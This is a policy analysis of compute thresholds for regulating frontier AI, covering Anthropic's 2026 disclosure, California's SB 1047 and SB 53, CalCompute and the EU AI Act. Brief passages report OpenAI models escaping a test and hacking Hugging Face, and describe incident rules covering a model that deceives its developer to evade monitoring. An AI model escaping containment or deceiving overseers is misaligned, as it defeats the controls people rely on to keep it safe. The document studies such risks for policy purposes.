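*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) starts from the difficulty of identifying dangerous models. Regulators cannot test a model before it exists, and testing every model afterward would be expensive. They therefore need a cheap measure that is available early and has some connection to how dangerous a model is.

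Training compute is a fairly good basis for a threshold. A developer can calculate it in advance from the planned number of parameters and tokens, and a compute provider can check the figure. It is related to capability through scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls as compute rises. The threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will normally end up with a weaker model.

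Training cost also rises with compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and one of 10^25 about $14 million. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, lists this as one of six advantages of thresholds, because it lets regulators single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers.

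Both works describe the threshold as a filter. Heim and Koessler want it to trigger notification and testing, and want a model's safeguards to be based on the test results rather than the compute figure. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to file a report and run some tests, but a dangerous model below it may not be tested at all, so it is better to set the threshold somewhat too low than too high.

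### Early objections

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of a threshold and misdescribed the existing rules. They conceded that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually. Their reply works against the complaint about proxies, because they treat the threshold as a filter, and a filter can be crude. It is weaker against the warning about obsolescence, because a filter that lets the wrong models through doesn't serve its purpose.

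Capabilities are also less predictable than loss. The Institute for Law and AI's article gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored, but either way a regulator can't tell from a compute figure which abilities a model has.

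Other critics worried about how many models a fixed threshold would eventually cover. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the executive order was issued. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that roughly 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

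Others warned that the threshold could miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10^26, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or talk out of their safety rules than comparable American models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that fixed thresholds may both miss risky small models and overregulate harmless large ones, according to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

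Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few leading developers has to rise as everyone trains larger models, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving it in each direction, including that society may get better at defending itself, which would justify raising it. The laws mostly leave this choice for later; California's, for example, requires a yearly review of its definitions.

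### What Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure was part of a discussion about slowing AI development. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached an agreed milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though compute is still perhaps the most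 important resource for research.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on X the same day that a rule based only on 10^26 may miss strong models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covers his comments in detail in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers.

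McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models would be newly covered. The company deserves some credit for asking for a rule that would burden it more than most, although it is also advertising its efficiency.

McCandlish also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the platform, and that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold alone. The evidence for this is limited, because McCandlish gave no compute figure for the models involved and acknowledged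 having no access to other developers' training data. The threshold may also not have been the only gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces state recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, which would be needed whatever the size of the model.

### Which Claude models?

Kaplan and McCandlish did not list the models, and readers disagreed about the implications within hours. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the statement to cover most of Anthropic's frontier models and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim concerned "most of the Claude models we released this year". This wording allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have taken more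 than 10^26. Nesov guessed that the models below the threshold include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

Nesov also revised an earlier estimate in public, and the revision shows how loosely outsiders can pin these numbers down. Nesov had supposed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and saw 120 tokens per parameter. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, that gives:

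6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26

The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25

Parameters count twice in this calculation because a larger model also gets more tokens. Cutting the parameters by less than a third and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters therefore reduces the total by a factor of four, which moves the model from well above the American threshold to just below it. Any count of models above 10^26 that relies on outside estimates has the same weakness, including the forecasts of a very large number of regulated models.

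Nesov's reading of the wording seems right. The disclosure is consistent with a threshold that still covers Anthropic's very largest models. But it also means that some models fell below the threshold even though they were at the frontier when released, which is the most serious kind of error for a filter.

The threshold's exclusion of some frontier models matters less in practice for Anthropic than for some other developers. California's law covers any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26, as the National Law Review explains, so a single large run brings the company under supervision. The law's duties do not apply to a developer whose models all fall below the threshold, however capable those models are.

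### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single numerical scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed for a fixed capability after *t* years is

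compute needed = original compute ÷ 6^t

A capability that required 10^26 operations would then require about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Older research, cited in the Institute for Law and AI's article, put the gain at one doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows both rates and the number of H100s needed to complete the run in 90 days at 40% utilization.

| Years later | At 2.5-fold a year | At sixfold a year |
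|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 (32,000 H100s) | 10^26 (32,000 H100s) |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 (13,000) | 1.7 × 10^25 (5,400) |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 (5,100) | 2.8 × 10^24 (900) |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^24 (2,000) | 4.6 × 10^23 (150) |

The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023, just over three years ago, so the last row roughly describes its current position. If the officials who chose it had a particular level of capability in mind, reaching that level would now take less than 10^25 operations at either rate. Lowering the threshold tenfold would also gain only about 15 months at sixfold a year, or two and a half years at the slower rate.

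The true rate could be higher now. OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This sevenfold acceleration doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, because larger training runs also reduce loss, and loss on one company's code is a narrow measure.

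The table may overstate what an ordinary team can do. It assumes that the team knows the better methods, but laboratories keep many of theirs secret. Some methods may also help large runs more than small ones. On the other hand, the table leaves out shortcuts such as distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and obtains much of the larger model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. New York's bill originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

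### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Training now involves much more than one long pass through a body of text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Whether the compute used for this counts toward the threshold depends on the law.

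In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. It was also impractical to measure, because many developers may adapt the same model. Yet they cited research in which enhancements made after pre-training improved a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With a fivefold gain, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26. The recommendation looks harder to defend as developers put more compute into the work after pre-training.

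California, by contrast, counts compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). backslashN, citing a clarification by McCandlish, reports that Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, so a narrow definition of training probably doesn't explain the low numbers.

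Even a broad definition leaves open how to count the practice attempts a model writes. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 trillion tokens of practice attempts uses 10^25 operations, whether or not the developer trains on any of them. Some of that writing may also run on different machines from the training, or with a different provider. The work would then look like two ordinary jobs, although a regulator would want to see it as one large job.

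Universities often adapt open-weight models, and a cumulative count includes the operations used to train the original. If someone else trained the original model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a professor who adds 10^21 has a model above the threshold. California's vetoed 2024 bill addressed this by treating the adapted model as a separate one only if the fine-tuning itself exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. Some such rule seems necessary to keep a threshold from covering a great deal of harmless academic work.

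A training threshold does not count compute spent at run time. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can often get better results by paying for more of this work. A project with 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the European threshold, could have a model with 100 billion active parameters write about 50 billion tokens. In practice it would get fewer, because chips usually achieve lower utilization when generating text than when training. That is still enough to run many copies of a capable model for weeks, and an overseer could not tell from a training threshold whether they were being used for research or for attacks on other people's computers.

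### When public machines come within range

A threshold of 10^26 hardly affects public computing programs. The Swiss machine with 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach it, and a shared facility is unlikely to give one project that much time. The same machine would reach 10^25 in only 29 days, so if the threshold were lowered to that level, reportable training could happen at an academic computing center.

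The computation needed to reach a given capability falls over time, which has a similar effect without any change in the law. At the sixfold annual rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take the Swiss machine about 48 days to reproduce a year later and eight days after two years. A project with a tenth of the machine could then do it in 80 days. That is still a very large grant by academic standards, but it leaves the rest of the machine for other users.

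However, to match last year's frontier, a university team would also need data, engineers and compute for the experiments that come before a final run. A team with enough machine time for only one run could copy a published method but would struggle to invent a frontier one. Public users are therefore more likely to follow the leading laboratories at some distance than to overtake them.

That is some comfort, but a capability can still do harm after other developers have moved ahead. If a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers in 2026, an equivalent university model could do the same in 2028 unless the hospital had improved its defenses. The university might also release its model's parameters for download, after which nobody could withdraw the model.

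Public compute also weakens the argument that thresholds spare those who can't afford to comply. Normally, a developer needs a lot of money to buy enough compute to exceed a threshold. But a start-up with no revenue could receive a grant of 7 million H100-hours, worth about $14 million at the price used above, and cross 10^25 without the staff to write a safety report. This is a good reason to give such a team help with its duties, or lighter ones, but not for exempting it from all disclosure about the model.

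### Revenue, research spending and tests of capability

Legislators have mostly dealt with small developers by adding a second test based on company size. In California, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a State Assembly analysis. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million a year, including affiliates' revenue, and reserves the most demanding duties for developers above both the computing and revenue thresholds. New York adopted California's language in its March 2026 amendments.

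Other proposals use different measures of size. The tests in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, include annual AI research spending above $500 million, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees in AI work. Research spending has an advantage over revenue as a test because it can cover a well-funded laboratory that hasn't sold anything yet.

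Neither measure suits the users of public compute. Public programs serve people who could not buy the machine time themselves, so a test of wealth excludes most of them. Tests of AI revenue or AI spending would leave out nearly every university and small research team. A test of gross revenue, read literally, might count a large university with a hospital as a large developer, since it can take in well over $500 million a year, but would not count a start-up with a stronger model.

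Anthropic's proposal has the same limitation because its recommended threshold of 10^25 operations is for large developers. If "large" is defined as it is in California, the lower threshold would cover more Claude models but would still not cover a start-up that trained an equally strong model on a public machine. The table applies each kind of trigger to such a start-up, assuming it has little revenue and trained its model with 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

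| Trigger | When the answer is available | Does it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Before training | No |
| 10^25 operations | Before training | Yes |
| 10^25 operations and $500 million in revenue | Before training | No |
| Dangerous capability in tests | After at least some training | Yes, if someone runs the tests |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by relevant capabilities and update the definition regularly. According to Farella Braun + Martel's summary, the 2025 California report would also consider how people can access a model and where they use it. A small model that helps design malware would get attention, while a large one used only for business analytics might not.

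Heim and Koessler began with the difficulty of testing capabilities. Someone has to know that a model exists before testing it, and good tests need experts, time and access. A large company can pay for these. A university group might not know that its model needs testing, particularly if it meant to study protein chemistry or software bugs rather than build a chatbot. Capability tests therefore work better as a second step, after a signal that is easier to obtain. Loss is a possible signal, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds, and only the developer can measure it, so it doesn't help an authority find a developer it has never heard of.

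Lighter duties may work better than exemptions. A later analysis by the California State Assembly describes rules under which a developer that meets only the compute threshold has to publish a high-level transparency report, while richer developers have to do more. A state could apply the same approach at 10^25, requiring a short notification from every developer above that threshold and reserving the costly work for companies that can pay for it. The notification would take especially little extra work on a public machine, because applicants already have to tell the operator how much machine time they want and what they plan to do with it.

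## California: one bill with customer checks, a threshold and a public cloud

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) combined a training threshold, customer checks and a public cloud. It passed both houses in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which kept the threshold and the plan for a public cloud, called CalCompute, but left out the customer checks. The state therefore plans to create a new compute provider without requiring it, or any other provider, to find out what its largest customers are training.

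### The threshold in SB 1047

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, regardless of what they paid. A university group with free time on a public machine would therefore have faced the same threshold as a company paying full price, which makes this a better test for public computing than the revenue test that replaced it.

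The cost test was also flawed because it would have exempted larger and larger runs as computing became cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, but would cost only $70 million at $1. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the bill adjusted the dollar threshold only for inflation.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

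### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, joined by a network of over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. The bill did not specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit. Colossus, at about twice the threshold in March 2025, would have qualified, but the planned Swiss machine with 10,000 H100s would not.

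At 40% utilization, a cluster exactly at the limit needs about 29 days for a training run of 10^26 operations, and a smaller cluster takes longer. A cluster of 32,000 H100s, which is below the limit in either number format, needs 90 days. Its operator could have hosted the training of a covered model with no duty to ask who the customer was. The high limit would have kept the number of affected operators very small, but it would also have excluded some of the training runs that the rest of the bill was meant to cover.

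Above the limit, the duty began when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator then needed written procedures to:

- collect the customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and means of payment, including card and account numbers or cryptocurrency wallets
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- verify the information and repeat the assessment before each use, if the customer used compute on this scale repeatedly
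- log the internet addresses from which the customer reached or administered the machines, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

These checks would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones, unlike those in the federal proposal of January 2024. An investigator could have learned from them who had used a cluster and for what declared purpose, but only if the attorney general requested the information. The bill required operators to verify a customer's details only after repeated use, so a developer who needed the cluster once could have given a false name with little risk of discovery.

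The bill also didn't say how quickly a customer had to be able to reach the compute threshold to have "enough" compute. A customer with 3,200 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, and an operator would have had to decide whether that counted. The penalties gave operators little reason to be cautious. A first violation carried a fine of up to $50,000, which is tiny compared with the $140 million cost of a training run. Later violations carried fines of up to $100,000 each, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

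SB 1047's customer checks probably would not have applied to CalCompute, the public cloud in the same bill, however large it grew. The duty to run the checks fell on any "person" who operated a cluster, and the bill defined a person with a list of private bodies that ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". There is some room to disagree, because the list includes corporations and the regents who govern the University of California are legally a corporation. But the word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental.

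### What SB 53 kept and dropped

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | All developers of such models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
| Duties before training | Security, ability to shut down, safety protocol | None tied to the start of training |
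| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Operators of large clusters | Customer checks, seven years of records | No duties |
| CalCompute plan due | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

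Newsom argued that the bill as a whole would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported, so his veto does not show any particular objection to customer checks. He formed an expert group to advise on a replacement. The group urged lawmakers to increase transparency in how companies make and operate AI models. Its final recommendations appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which SB 53's findings cite as a basis for the law.

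Legislators do not appear to have explained publicly why they left the cluster duty out of SB 53. The most likely reason is that the duty suited a law like SB 1047, which would have given officials ways to intervene before and during training, whereas SB 53 relies mostly on what developers publish and report. The findings also cite the aim of not burdening smaller companies, but this is a poor explanation because almost no small company operates 50,000 H100s.

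*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The obvious independent evidence for a claim about the size of a training run is the compute provider's record of the job, but SB 53 does not require anyone to keep that record.

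The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider how far someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. A cluster operator's records would be well suited to that, so the department has a reason to reconsider the duty that the legislature dropped.

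### CalCompute in the statute

SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute but leaves the decision on whether to build it for later. The consortium sits within the Government Operations Agency and has 14 unpaid members: four from universities and national laboratories, four technology experts, three from labor organizations, and three from groups such as consumer advocates. The statute does not reserve a seat for an expert in AI safety or security. SB 1047 did not reserve one on its CalCompute consortium either, though it required experts in both fields on its Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations for developers.

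The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it, which seems to rule out a program that only provides vouchers for commercial clouds. CalCompute would therefore be a new compute provider.

The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027. It must describe California's existing computing infrastructure, estimate costs, suggest funding sources, and make recommendations on governance, workforce and partnerships. It must also recommend rules for using CalCompute, including a process for deciding which users and projects to support. The bill leaves the size of the machine to the consortium.

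The statute says that CalCompute should advance "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, but none of the required parts of the report mentions safety review, customer checks or reporting to an authority. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version described CalCompute as supporting "AI research and safety testing", but the final text does not mention safety testing. The consortium could add all of these under the rules for use, but it does not have to.

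The whole CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

### Where the work stood in December 2026

The legislature had not funded CalCompute. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), the state left the project out of its budget during a review in May. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says on its website that officials cannot appoint the 14 members without an appropriation.

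An independent group then organized its own consortium with the agency's approval. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group already had the necessary connections. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and members of other organizations, such as New York's Empire AI initiative, and expects to publish a report by January 1.

That report might not count as the one the law requires, because the statute calls for a report from a consortium that state officials have appointed. Legislators could still use a private group's work. The statute's deadline arguably doesn't apply until the money arrives. The state's register of required reports, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the January deadline but no filed report.

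The group's plans include some work on safety. In a funding appeal, CalCompute, the nonprofit named after the planned cloud, lists questions for its report, including who may use the machines and for what, whether someone could abuse the system, and which safeguards should apply to users' workloads. It also intends to study how people could misuse open-weight models on the platform. The appeal does not mention telling a safety authority about large training runs. The group planned to finish its work on governance and rules for use in October 2026, but an undated page by the UC CalCompute Coalition still lists all seven parts of the report as in progress.

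In a report of November 16, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommends a larger safety role for CalCompute, according to StateScoop. Independent researchers could use a publicly owned machine to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations would fund the machine. CalCompute would then help to oversee private developers, which is a good use for it and rarely needs anything near 10^26 operations. StateScoop's account does not mention any proposal for overseeing CalCompute's own users. Such oversight would not be simple, because a researcher who tests whether a model can write malware runs much the same jobs as someone who wants the malware. An operator would need to know about the project as well as the workload.

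According to the Governor of California, the same state report proposes baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the shutdown idea comes from SB 1047. The new proposal would require companies to prepare shutdown procedures, whereas SB 1047 also placed that duty on cluster operators. The operator matters more on a shared public machine because it can stop a job even when the research group is unavailable or refuses.

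The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on them from January.

Other public machines may arrive before CalCompute. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, and that the University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. If the colleges spent all $21 million renting H100s at $2 an hour, they would get about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is far below California's threshold but above the European one. Rules written only for CalCompute would not apply to such a network.

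### A university model above 10^26

Suppose the University of California runs CalCompute, and a research group on one of its campuses uses it to train a general-purpose language model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per H100-hour, the group would receive about $167 million in free machine time, so the example is meant more to test the law than to predict a likely case.

The model is a frontier model under SB 53 because its training uses more than 10^26 operations and it is a foundation model. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so an equally large model that only forecast the weather would probably not qualify. A group that added a little training to another developer's frontier model would probably not count as a "frontier developer", since it must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute.

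It is less clear whether the group is a frontier developer. The law applies this term to a "person", but doesn't define that word or exempt universities. California courts have sometimes read "person" as excluding public bodies unless a statute includes them, so the University of California could argue that the law doesn't apply to it, an argument not open to Stanford as a private university.

If the law does apply, the group's duties depend on whose revenue counts. A research group is rarely a separate legal entity, so the developer is probably the university, whose revenue is far above $500 million. The group would then have the same duties as Google. If the same researchers founded a start-up with little revenue, they would have only the lighter duties, unless the university controlled the start-up and was therefore its affiliate.

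| Duty in SB 53 | University counts as a large developer | Start-up with little revenue | Public university is not a "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about the model on release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | Yes | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, normally every three months | No | No |
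| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Civil fines | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |

None of these duties requires the developer to tell the state that training has begun. The developer must disclose the basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, only when it makes the model available to others. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. The start-up could therefore train a model above the threshold, use it internally for a year and share it with outside testers without telling the state or the public anything.

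It would have to report a critical safety incident, but the definition is narrow. Theft of the model's parameters counts only if it results in death or injury, so copying the whole model from CalCompute would not by itself trigger a report. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

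CalCompute's operator would not have to tell anyone about the training run, because SB 53 puts no duties on compute providers. But if the university is both the operator and the developer, an incident that CalCompute's engineers discovered would arguably count as discovered by the university, which would then have 15 days to report it. If the research group came from Stanford, the same engineers would have no such duty. They could use the public reporting channel, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only reports from developers.

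### Who, how much, for what, with what result, and who is told

CalCompute's operators would probably know who its users are, because the statute calls for a process to choose them. But that process is designed to select worthy projects, and the statute does not require applicants to disclose their owners or funding sources. This matters most for start-ups, which are among the intended users in the nonprofit's plan.

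There is no plan yet for measuring how much computing each user receives. The statute sets no maximum allocation and does not require the operator to add up the computing used across a user's projects. Any cloud service has to meter its machines, so the usage figures would exist, but nobody has proposed converting those figures into operations and comparing them with the 10^26 threshold.

Applicants would presumably describe their planned work, and the nonprofit's question about workload safeguards suggests that someone might check whether they follow the plan. To learn the results, CalCompute would depend on what users chose to publish. SB 53 requires developers to publish a few facts about a frontier model when they release it, but a user could train a model on CalCompute with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the law's threshold, without reporting anything about it.

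The weakest point is who would be notified. The Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential reports from developers and could also receive a notice from CalCompute, but neither the statute nor the nonprofit's appeal provides for one. CalCompute could fix much of this without new legislation by making notification a condition of use. It would also have to determine how much of its users' information it can keep private. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law, but not a public computing center's own files on its users. A start-up with a valuable model might hesitate to describe its plans in an application that a competitor could request.

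## The European Union: a 10^25 threshold and public machines that can cross it

California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, and few public machines could reach its threshold in a reasonable time. The European Union's threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of California's and applies to developers of every size. The Union also helps pay for supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, could train a model above the threshold in about 12 days.

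### The presumption and what follows from it

The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, has a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and gives large models that generate text or images as the typical example.

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the Union must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law adds further duties for models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, places a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after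 an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should learn of a large training run before it ends. California's law does not require developers to give this notice.

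A developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The threshold is therefore the kind of filter Heim and Koessler recommend, with the burden of proof on the developer. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

The Union amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Service Desk's edition, based on the law as of July 27, 2026, marks no amendments to Article 51. The Commission can still change the threshold, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change, but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

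### Who is responsible when the computer is public

The AI Act puts the duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. (This is not the same as a "compute provider".) Giving the model away counts as placing it on the market. The definition expressly includes public authorities and agencies, so a public university in Europe could not argue, as the University of California might, that the law does not cover public bodies.

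The owner of a supercomputer has no duty to notify anyone of a customer's model. A joint European body usually owns the newer European machines and entrusts their operation to a hosting entity, such as a national computing center, as EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) sets out. Under the AI Act, only the user who trains the model is a provider, though a computing center becomes one if it develops and releases a model itself, as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center has done. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the coordinator.

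Two limits on the law matter more for public machines than for commercial ones. The first is an exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university group could use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model, study it privately for a year and probably have no obligations to the AI Office. If the group then released the model for public download, the model would normally lose the exemption.

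The second concerns adapted models. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This exempts most academic fine-tuning, but it also exempts much larger modifications. If the original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a team could add almost 4 × 10^25 operations, about seven weeks of JUPITER's entire capacity, before the guidelines treated it as a provider.

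### EuroHPC and its AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) owns the machines and pools money from the Union and participating countries. It has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It also oversees 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with training and technical support, and 13 smaller "Antennas". The AI Factories are spread over 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion. When EuroHPC began funding them in 2024, its stated aims included large-scale training of general-purpose models, so the Union intended some users to do the kind of work the AI Act regulates.

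Users can apply through three modes for industry and one for research:

| Access mode | Intended users | Amount | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups, small companies and beginners | Small | Eligibility and technical checks, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and small companies with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |
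| Large Scale | Industrial users with larger AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours over at most a year | An industrial innovation group, with two deadlines a month |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies | A fixed allocation for 6 months | Peer review, about a month |

EuroHPC reserves up to 30% of its share of machine time for the industrial modes, according to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025). Small AI companies pay nothing. Some winners of awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, skip further evaluation and get priority.

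Eligibility depends on where the applicant is located. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists more than 40 eligible countries for the machines acquired before 2020, including Britain, Israel, Switzerland, Tunisia and Türkiye. The list contains nothing about an applicant's parent company, so a German subsidiary of a foreign group seems to qualify.

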